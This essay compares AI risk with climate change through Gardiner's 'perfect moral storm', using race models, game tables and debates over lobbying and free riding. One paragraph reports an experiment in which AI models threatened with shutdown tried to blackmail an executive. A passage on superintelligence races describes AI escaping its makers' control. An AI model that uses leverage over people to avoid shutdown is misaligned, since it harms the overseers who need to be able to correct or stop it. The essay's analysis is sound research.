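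Some binding rules do exist, such as the European Union's AI Act, but their reach is regional. Institutions may also be too slow for AI, whereas Gardiner thinks that warming is too slow for politicians who look no further than the next election. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that societies with inconsistent values and rules have survived partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin of error, and that AI that matched human abilities in general would remove that margin. A reform that lengthened politicians' horizons would do little to help a legislature act within weeks.

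Vested interests are a simpler parallel. According to an opinion piece in Independent Australia, some people make "colossal amounts of money" from business as usual with superintelligence, as they do with climate change. Chatonsky expects AI companies to lobby against anything that slows them down. But modern economies have depended on fossil fuels for generations and on advanced AI for only a few years. Restraint should therefore be less disruptive now than later, when more businesses have reorganised their work around AI.

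Uncertainty about AI is more fundamental than uncertainty about warming, as the dispute over one experiment shows. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic placed sixteen leading models in a simulated firm, gave them access to its emails and threatened them with shutdown. According to Chatonsky, a majority tried to blackmail the executive responsible. He takes this as evidence that a model with a goal may choose harmful means when something threatens that goal. Sornette and colleagues think the models were reproducing patterns in human writing, where people with great leverage over others often coerce them. They still consider the behaviour dangerous. They doubt that developers can train it away, and they want governance to concentrate on the speed and scale at which AI amplifies it. A government that wanted to delay action could cite this disagreement.

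Countries without frontier models are in a similar position to Bangladesh, which suffers from emissions it did little to cause. These countries cannot set the safeguards on a model built elsewhere, and they may receive few of its benefits. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2024) argues that publicity about existential risk distracts people from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. Looking only at human extinction would miss most of this inequality, because extinction would affect everyone. Wealth and geography partly protect some countries from a warmer climate, but they would offer little protection against a system that nobody could control. The states with the most power over AI therefore have a selfish reason for caution that rich countries lack on climate.

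### Why people would spend too little on safety

The case for including future people rests more on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom than on Gardiner's model. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom described reductions in existential risk as global public goods, which markets may undersupply. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A country that lowers the risk of human extinction cannot reserve the benefit for its own citizens. Bostrom added that the harm from existential risks is far greater when the welfare of future generations is also counted.

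An example shows why this predicts too little spending. Suppose that a safety programme costs 100 and is worth 4 to each of 50 countries. Its total value is 200, twice the cost, but a country that paid for it alone would lose 96. Each country would prefer another to pay, so the programme may never start. This is the global storm, and the usual remedy is an enforceable agreement. A treaty that charged each country 2 would cover the cost and leave every country better off by 2.

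Suppose a larger programme costs 1,000 and is worth 500 to everyone alive and 500 to each of the next nineteen generations. Its total value is 10,000, ten times its cost. A world government that perfectly served living people would still reject it, because they would pay 1,000 for a benefit of 500. They could recover the other 500 by leaving their successors poorer in other ways, but if they cared only about themselves, they would do that anyway and still skip the programme. A treaty among living people cannot remove this second obstacle unless they care about later generations.

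Bostrom's argument implies that people will spend less on safety than it is worth, though they could still spend a good deal. Living people want to survive too, and one large country could fund a programme without any treaty if the programme were worth more to that country than it cost. The argument applies equally to defence against asteroids, but nobody profits from an asteroid, whereas AI developers can profit from the activity that creates the risk. With AI, people neglect a back-loaded good, safety research, while pursuing a front-loaded one, the immediate returns from more capable systems. That combination makes Bostrom's argument useful for extending Gardiner's account.

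Human extinction still differs from the pure intergenerational problem in who loses. In the pure problem, later generations exist and suffer from what their predecessors did. After extinction there would be no later generations, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can lose anything.

### Why gradual harm fits better than a sudden takeover

AI resembles climate change more closely if catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms, a possibility Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. She describes the process in four stages. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, grows as those systems react to one another, and eventually pushes society past a threshold from which it cannot recover. One of her examples is a government that increases surveillance, meets resistance from its citizens and responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic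 institutions each time.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and smaller nations must join an American or a Chinese bloc or face economic isolation. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response.

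Kasirzadeh's metaphor has the same source as Gardiner's, but she uses it to describe a convergence of harms, while he uses it to describe a convergence of obstacles that prevent people from acting well in the face of harm. Her scenario would be a perfect moral storm in Gardiner's sense only if the same conditions also made it hard for people to stop what they were doing.

There is good reason to think firms would release AI systems that leave them all worse off. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms can earn 1 unit by releasing a system that does 3 units of damage, spread evenly over all the firms. A firm bears only 0.003 units of the damage from its own system, so it gains by releasing it whatever the others do. No single firm's system looks like a threat to civilisation, but if every firm releases one, each earns 1, bears 3 and ends up with −2. This is the same tragedy of the commons as in the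 climate case.

Decisive risk gives the firm different incentives. Suppose a single system has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, including the firm's owners. If they value their survival at 100, releasing the system brings them an expected loss of 10 for a gain of 1. They would release it only if they underestimated the danger or thought a rival would soon release something just as dangerous. This makes decisive AI risk more like the risk from nuclear weapons than like climate change. Kasirzadeh quotes a similar contrast from the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that a handful of powerful actors control nuclear weapons, while climate change results from the small effects of everyone's choices.

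Even accumulative risk matches climate change imperfectly. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, but lost jobs, forged videos and cyberattacks have no common unit. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify critical thresholds and to calculate how the harms combine. She also allows for partial recoveries as harms accumulate. A society may repair some of the damage to its institutions within a few years, but it cannot easily take back the carbon dioxide it has emitted. The collapse in her scenario also ruins many of the people who helped to cause it, so accumulation makes AI more like Gardiner's global storm but not more like his intergenerational one.

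Accumulated harms may also fall short of an existential catastrophe, since humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports her claim that a crisis can spread, but it does not rule out recovery, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues similarly that harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth could become catastrophic by making one another worse. He claims only that this outcome is plausible.

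The two kinds of risk also call for different institutions. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they learn, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. For decisive risk, she recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. These controls could begin with the few companies and governments able to build the most capable systems.

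## The view that AI is a race among a few living actors

Gardiner's account may not fit AI if a few companies and governments decide how AI develops and a disaster would ruin them along with everyone else. In the example of four generations, G1 pollutes because it gains 1 and loses nothing from its own pollution. If G1 expected to lose even 2 from that pollution, it would stop. The head of an AI company who thinks its next system might kill everyone within ten years has the same kind of reason to stop.

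People who take this view can explain reckless AI development without any conflict between generations. Each developer fears that a less careful rival will win, so it takes risks it would rather avoid. The parties to this arms race are alive at the same time and can negotiate. They need treaties and inspections, but they don't need anyone to represent people who do not exist yet. Most of this argument comes from writers on AI races, who were not replying to Gardiner.

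### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much later work builds. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that lowers its safety from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore adds 0.2 to its score, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent instead of 10.

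Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Nobody in the model can pass the harm on to someone else, yet the teams still take risks, because a careful team may lose to a careless one.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the first case, no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more,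 the teams choose total safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and five teams each choose 1/5.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.3 and enmity between the teams is 1. If the leader set its safety level above 0.3, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the second team has less to gain from overtaking, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.6.

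The table gives the probability of disaster from the authors' formulas when µ is 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity always increases the risk, and extra teams usually do. Extra teams can reduce it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

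Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information more surprising. Ignorance is safest, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But the lower rows of the table show that full openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is moderate. The researchers recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and warn that secrecy can make trust harder to establish.

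Newer models support the 2013 model's result about the number of competitors but complicate its result about information. In a model from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more firms enter the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They found that low risk allows racing to continue indefinitely and high risk rules it out. They also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance is safest. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once. Firms that have to keep to a slower pace over time need a way to see that their rivals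 are doing the same.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some behavioural evidence. In its experiment, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. However, they faced no real catastrophe, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to rivals than of how they respond to mortal danger.

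De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, place AI races within the wider theory of collective action. In a summary of the paper, de Neufville distinguishes competitive races, in which individual and collective interests diverge, from coordination problems such as agreeing on a common platform, in which they mostly align. A race might bring beneficial AI sooner, but it becomes dangerous when the desire to win conflicts with the general interest in safety. He also asks whether one actor's effort is enough or many must contribute. For example, one laboratory could discover a safety technique that everyone can use, but restraint may fail if a single capable developer carries on. De Neufville and Baum consider government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities, and conclude that none can solve every collective action problem.

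### Why a race to superintelligence may be self-defeating

Some American commentators want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, in a project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind this proposal are reasons against it. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by the proposal's advocates. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

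On those assumptions, a race could start a war. A system that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's survival, so the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete. Better security would give the rival more reason to use force, because it could no longer keep pace by stealing the technology.

The winner might also lose control of the AI it had built. To give one state a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so fast that others could not catch up, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that made it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so a project intended to defend liberal democracy could make a coup much easier.

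Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation best whatever the other state did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

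They admit that a state might race knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build its system. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would remove the United States' reason to race.

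Such an agreement would need inspections that proved compliance without exposing military secrets. Inspections work best when military uses of a technology are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology is not embedded in the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need huge data centres that other countries could observe, although they note that training spread over many sites could be harder to detect. A more immediate difficulty is that a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business until late in its development, because companies develop their most capable models as commercial products.

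### A game between two developers

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on how bad the racers think a disaster would be. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the 10 and so expects 5. A disaster subtracts D from each developer's payoff. The risk of disaster is zero if neither races, 15 per cent if one does and 20 per cent if both do.

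| A's expected payoff | Formula | D = 20 | D = 40 | D = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Only A races** | 10 − 0.15D | 7 | 4 | −8 |
| **Only B races** | −0.15D | −3 | −6 | −18 |
| **Both race** | 5 − 0.2D | 1 | −3 | −19 |

When D is 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing if B holds back (7 against 5) and also if B races (1 against −3). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 5 each they would get if both held back.

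When D is 40, the game is a stag hunt. A now prefers to hold back if B does (5 against 4), but still prefers to race if B races (−3 against −6). A should hold back only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that B will. If D rises to 80, A needs to be only more than 12.5 per cent sure.

When D is 120, holding back is A's best choice whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by doing the same and −8 by racing. If B races, A gets −18 by holding back and −19 by racing. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when D passes 33⅓. Once D passes 100, holding back is best whatever the other actor does.

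The prize and the probabilities are the same throughout, so which game a developer thinks it is playing depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be. If A believes D is 120 and B believes it is 20, A will hold back and B will race. Evidence that persuaded B that D is higher could make B hold back, as a treaty with fines could.

Fear does not always lead to restraint, though. The result for D = 120 depends on the extra 5 percentage points of risk that a second racer adds. If the risk were 15 per cent whether one or both raced, A could not reduce it by holding back alone, so A would join a race that B had already started, however large D was. Someone who expects others to build a dangerous system anyway may reason this way.

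Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, obtain a similar pattern from a fuller model of two states that can race or pause. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about how to build superintelligence is low (σ = 0.1 in the model), their formulas imply that both states race when this multiple is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. When one state is ahead, it may also happen that the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

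Roussel and colleagues think a pause may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes. But a government gives up much less by creating an institute than by pausing, so these examples are weak evidence that any state is afraid enough to pause.

### The dispute over the stag hunt in climate ethics

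DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, had already drawn the same lesson about climate change. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. DeCanio and Fremstad judged that 25 of these could describe climate negotiations, and that the right one depends mainly on how severe the risks of warming are and how governments perceive them. If the risks are severe, the talks look more like a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, than a prisoner's dilemma.

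Smead and Sandler cited this work when they urged Gardiner to pay more attention to the stag hunt. In their view, the prisoner's dilemma is about whether cooperation can last once countries have achieved it, while the stag hunt is about how to achieve it. Smead, Sandler and colleagues later used computer simulations to illustrate the difficulty of achieving cooperation in *A Bargaining Game Analysis of International Climate Negotiations*. Players bargained over how to halve their total emissions and adjusted their demands after seeing what the others had asked for. Agreements were stable once reached, but the players often failed to reach one and went back to business as usual.

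In Smead and colleagues' model, agreement became much less likely as the number of players grew, and more likely when they expected failure to be worse. It was also more likely when a few players produced a large share of emissions. Among eight players, the success rate rose from 20 to 61 per cent as the two largest players' combined share of emissions rose from a quarter to about two thirds. The researchers advise caution in drawing policy lessons from such a simple model. But if its results apply to AI, a race among a few large developers should be easier to stop than climate change.

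Gardiner did not object to using different games for different parts of the climate problem, but he did object to DeCanio and Fremstad's starting assumption that there is "no economic or geopolitical advantage to be gained" if both countries pollute instead of both cutting emissions. He complained that this appears to rule out buck-passing between generations. He also rejected the hope that better scientific understanding would resolve the problem, since a government can understand the danger and still leave it to its successors.

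### How far Gardiner's reply applies to AI

Gardiner's reply is much weaker if an AI disaster would come soon. In the two-developer game, A and B themselves bear the loss D, so they can prefer joint restraint without caring about future people. Katzke and Futerman similarly appeal only to a state's interest in its own survival. The assumption Gardiner criticises in the climate case is reasonable here, and evidence of danger could persuade even a selfish government.

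That evidence might not arrive in time. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that countries gradually learn from environmental damage that cooperation is worthwhile, whereas an AI race might be over after a single round. Gardiner would dispute the claim about climate, since much of the damage from today's emissions will appear too late to teach the people responsible. But the claim about AI is a serious problem for anyone who expects fear to end the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

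Gardiner's reply also still applies to losses that the developers don't count. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer 20, and harm to later generations would add another 100 if the developers gave it full weight. Developers who care only about themselves face the prisoner's dilemma, but they would hold back whatever their rivals did if they also counted the later harm. Delay has a similar effect, because a leader who expects to be gone before a disaster happens may treat a loss of 120 as if it were 20. In these cases the race model correctly describes what the developers do, and Gardiner's account explains why their estimate of D is so low.

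Katzke and Futerman come close to this point when they contrast a state's view of the danger with humanity's. They quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. They say their own argument does not require states to be so selfless. That is true if a state's own expected losses are large enough to deter it, but otherwise something like Compton's attitude is needed.

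The developers also leave living people elsewhere out of their calculations. When D is 20, A gains 2 by racing alone instead of holding back, and exposes the whole world to a 15 per cent risk of disaster. The people at risk are A's contemporaries, so the case involves Gardiner's global storm but not his intergenerational one.

The players in a race also have more than one aim, unlike the single-minded actors in the models. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American governing party is also competing to win the next election, which may lead it to favour short-term policies over the country's long-term interests. This is close to the institutional failure that Gardiner calls obliviousness, and it can distort a government's decisions even when most of the people at risk are already alive.

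Even a successful agreement could fail to protect later generations. Two governments might agree not to build AI systems they could not control, then use the ones they could to entrench their power. The agreement would be the stag in a stag hunt for these governments, because it removed the danger they feared most, but it could be what Gardiner calls a shadow solution for people born under the resulting regimes.

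## The view that the framework misreads why societies fail to act

Some critics doubt Gardiner's explanation even for climate change. In both his account and the race models, the structure of people's choices leads them to a result they do not want. Several critics reply that some people do want that result and have the power to get it. Others think that grand diplomacy normally fails and cheap technology succeeds, or that people do not recognise their own part in the harm. These explanations call for different remedies, so which one is right matters for AI as well.

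### Free riding and conflict within countries

People who think of climate change as a prisoner's dilemma want enforceable treaties mainly because they fear free riders, who benefit from other people's restraint without contributing. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that this fear explains much less of the failure to act than scholars assume. They think the main conflict is inside each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. A coal company opposes a carbon tax because the tax would cut its income, and it would oppose the tax even if every other country already had one.

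Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites. They reason that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would match one another's efforts and do little without a treaty. They found that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. The European Union, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States had abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. They also argue that much of the evidence for free riding fits their theory equally well. A government may reject a treaty because it fears that other countries will cheat, or because its domestic coal industry persuaded it to.

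Surveys give this view some support. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. People were more willing to punish polluting countries with economic sanctions, which is closer to the remedy the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of collective action do not make the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. Suppose, for example, that each of five countries gains 2.5 from every unit of emissions that anyone cuts, and that a country's first unit costs it 1, its second 2, its third 3 and so on. Each country will cut two units without a treaty, whatever the others do, because a third would cost it 3 and gain it only 2.5. Yet each unit is worth 12.5 to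 the five countries together, so they would all be better off if each cut twelve. The countries therefore adopt climate policies independently while still free riding on a large scale.

The objection shows that independent action does not prove the absence of free riding. But it is not evidence that free riding is the main obstacle, and Aklin and Mildenberger stress the lack of such evidence in the title of their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The two explanations can also work together. According to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, the costs of action fall mainly on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. As a result, countries fail to cooperate.

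Gardiner can accept much of this, since he too thinks the usual prisoner's dilemma misdescribes climate politics. But the distributive theory is also a problem for his alternative. The people fighting over a carbon tax are alive today, and those who want the tax sometimes win. If enough of them won in enough countries, they would protect future people without a global constitutional convention. Gardiner's best answer is that future people have no part in the fight, so the winners may stop once they have secured what they want for themselves.

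### The power of capital over states

In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, the philosopher Matthias Fritsch (2026) accepts Gardiner's account of conflict between generations but thinks it leaves out an equally important cause. Gardiner says the problem "runs deeper" than fossil fuel interests and hostile politicians, but Fritsch replies that these forces are themselves deep. He proposes adding "economic corruption" to moral corruption.

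Fritsch's argument extends beyond bribes and campaign donations to states' dependence on private companies for tax revenue, investment and jobs. A company that dislikes a proposed rule can threaten to move elsewhere, and governments compete to attract it. Competition also forces companies to think in the short term and leave others to bear costs such as pollution. Fritsch cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that fossil fuel subsidies came to $7 trillion in 2022, or about 7 per cent of world output. Direct payments are a much smaller part of that total than forgone tax and unpaid environmental damage, which is the kind of cost he has in mind.

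His remedy includes public ownership of energy resources and infrastructure. He does not think climate action must wait for the end of capitalism, or that ending it would be enough. He quotes the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who concedes that any economic system can pass burdens to future generations. Wright argues that democratic control of investment would at least make the balance between present and future interests a matter for public debate.

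Gardiner replies that his account is a necessary and central part of the explanation, but that he never meant it to be sufficient. He already counts markets among the institutions that fail future people, and he is willing to speak of economic corruption if the term covers more than capitalism. Some of the largest fossil fuel companies are state-owned, and the centrally planned Soviet bloc had a poor environmental record. A revolution could therefore replace the economic system and leave the storm in place. He also worries that people who disagree about socialism will find it harder to cooperate on climate if one side makes socialism a condition.

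The examples show that capitalism is not the only cause, but they do little to show that concentrated economic power matters less. A state oil company may have even easier access to ministers than a private one. Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger report in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that pro-carbon interests can capture policy in both autocracies and democracies, sometimes to very similar degrees. That finding supports Gardiner against a theory that blames capitalism alone. It also supports Fritsch's broader point that new political institutions need protection from the industries they are meant to control.

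A convention on AI would need the same protection, because governments want data centres and the companies that build them can choose among countries. The closest equivalent to Fritsch's remedy would be public ownership of the computing power needed to train the most capable models. That would remove shareholders' interest in moving quickly, but a government that owned the computers could still race for military advantage.

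### Lobbying and public opinion on AI

If the race between developers were the only obstacle to AI safety, companies would welcome a rule that bound all of them. But if companies resist because regulation would reduce their profits or power, they will oppose even a rule that binds their competitors too.

California's SB 1047 provides an imperfect test. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered all such developers doing business in the state. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The dispute looks more like a distributive fight than a case of rivals wishing that someone would restrain them all. But opponents also said that such rules should be national, and the bill could not have bound a Chinese laboratory with no business in California, so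 fear of foreign competition may have played a part.

Spending on the conflict has since grown. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. But industry does not always win. Much of it supported a proposal to keep states from regulating AI, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. Two months later California enacted SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

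These laws fit Aklin and Mildenberger's observation that governments act without waiting for a treaty. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection still applies, however, because a state might adopt the few safety rules that suit its own interests and still do far less than the world needs. It is also hard to tell the two explanations apart from what politicians say. A senator who says that regulation would hand victory to China may fear a race, or may be repeating a domestic lobby's most persuasive argument.

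Opinion polls in the United States have found widespread concern that AI is developing too fast. If public opinion set the pace, development would presumably be slower. The gap between what people say they want and what happens is easier to explain by unequal power than by a temptation that everyone shares. But people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, so the polls don't show whether they would stop using a useful product, or vote against a candidate they otherwise liked, to slow it down.

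### Ordinary failure and cheaper technology

Shahar and Schmidtz, who objected to Gardiner's storm metaphor, regard failure as normal for global diplomacy on hard problems, because leaders win applause for promises that their successors must keep and nobody can force a great power to comply. Shahar and Schmidtz therefore recommend, in *Climate accords and human progress*, looking at how progress has usually happened.

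Shahar and Schmidtz's main example is poverty. In 1972 more than 43 per cent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, and now fewer than 10 per cent do. They give most of the credit to trade, economic growth, and advances in medicine and public health, which many people pursued independently and largely in their own interests. They explain the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly. American chemical producers resisted controls until they had developed substitutes and faced differing local regulations. They then wanted international rules that would apply equally to all producers. Diplomats still had to settle difficult questions of fairness and timing, but innovation had already made agreement easier.

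The poverty example is weaker than it looks, because the people who built businesses and adopted new medicines could expect to benefit from them. People alive today get no similar reward for protecting the interests of future people. Gardiner responds that local action and innovation need institutions to correct incentives, and that no one would leave national defence to spontaneous local effort. The ozone case is a better model, but it supports both sides, because technology made the treaty possible and regulation helped create the demand for that technology.

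Fritsch reports that the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf argues against Gardiner that renewables have become cheaper than fossil fuels, so cutting emissions no longer requires the present generation to pay for benefits that only later generations will enjoy. If that is right, PIP2 fails, because a generation can do better for itself by not polluting.

Fritsch answers, following the geographer Brett Christophers, that investors care more about profit than price. Suppose a wind farm and an oil field each cost 100 to build. The wind farm produces cheaper energy, but competition keeps the price of electricity low, so its owner earns 6 a year. The oil field's owner earns 15. An investor who wants the highest return will choose the oil field. Fritsch adds that a 2023 UN report found that governments were planning about twice as much fossil fuel production as the 1.5°C limit would allow.

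Cheap renewables can also add to the supply of energy without replacing fossil fuels. Gardiner notes that economic growth has been outweighing the gains from cleaner energy, and cites UN figures showing that global emissions rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024. Shahar and Schmidtz point out that emissions per person have peaked in most high-income countries. Both facts are compatible with Moellendorf's claim that the conflict between generations has weakened, but it has not weakened enough to make global emissions fall.

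### Whether AI safety could become profitable

Some kinds of AI safety already have commercial value. A business that lets an AI system handle its accounts wants the system to follow instructions and keep its data private. If customers will pay more for a system with fewer failures, and the extra revenue exceeds the cost of preventing those failures, the developer has a financial reason to prevent them, even without a treaty or any concern for the future.

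Competition discourages safety measures that mainly protect outsiders. Suppose another 3 would pay for tests that reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The customer receives only a tiny share of that benefit, and a rival that skips the tests can charge less. Regulators could change these incentives by requiring every developer to run the tests or by holding developers liable for harm. A company that already tested its systems carefully would gain from rules that forced its rivals to do the same, much as American chemical producers gained when their competitors faced the same rules. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may partly reflect such an interest, although a company can also support a law because it believes in it.

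There are two reasons to expect less from this process than from renewables. First, a solar panel can replace a coal plant because both produce electricity, but the capabilities that make an advanced AI system dangerous may be the ones customers are buying. Second, making a system more reliable can lead people to trust it with more tasks. If a developer halves the rate of serious errors and customers then use the system for three times as many critical tasks, the number of serious errors rises by half. Emissions can rise in a similar way when energy gets cleaner but people use much more of it.

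### Jack, Jill and delegated responsibility

Dale Jamieson, another philosopher, thinks that part of the problem is in ordinary morality. In a 1992 essay that Vogel (2015) discusses in *Responsibility in the Commons*, he argued that people's usual idea of responsibility "collapses" when they apply it to problems such as climate change. That idea suits an identifiable person who deliberately harms another identifiable person nearby. Jamieson later illustrated the difficulty in *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* with six cases about a bicycle:

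1. Jack steals Jill's bicycle.
2. Jack and a group of strangers, acting independently, each take one part of it until nothing is left.
3. Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's.
4. Jack orders a second-hand bicycle, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the theft of Jill's on another continent.
5. Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up the materials that she would need for a bicycle.
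6. Jack and many strangers, acting independently, set off events that prevent many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles.

Jack plainly acts wrongly in Case 1. By Case 6, most of the features that made his act wrong are gone, and he may seem to be just getting on with his life. Jamieson thinks people see their own emissions in much the same way. He concludes that the global environment could be destroyed without anyone being responsible, and that people need new moral concepts.

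Gardiner agrees that people fail to grasp their responsibility but offers other explanations. One is that they understand it well enough but don't want to act. Jamieson rules this out because he believes anyone who really sees a moral reason will feel some motivation to follow it, a position called internalism. Gardiner also doubts that losing a bicycle is a fair comparison with famine or death. He prefers his own case of George, who throws fireworks over the poor parts of town.

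His main alternative is delegated responsibility. Citizens hand certain duties to governments because individuals would perform them badly. When this works, the duties disappear from daily life, so they seem strange and demanding when a government fails and they return. Gardiner imagines that the entire police force of upstate New York resigns and law and order vanish from Albany. Other Americans would not ordinarily have to patrol the streets with rifles. They would have to press the state and federal governments to act, and create new institutions if those governments proved hopeless. They should also avoid profiting from the disorder.

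On Gardiner's account of delegation, a person's main duty about climate change is political. Di Paola (2013) asks in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption* where the original duty came from. The fact that people once delegated a task does not explain why they must take it back when the delegate fails. With policing, the duty is easy to explain because everyone needs protection from violence. A duty to protect people three centuries from now requires a further moral argument, which Gardiner's account does not contain.

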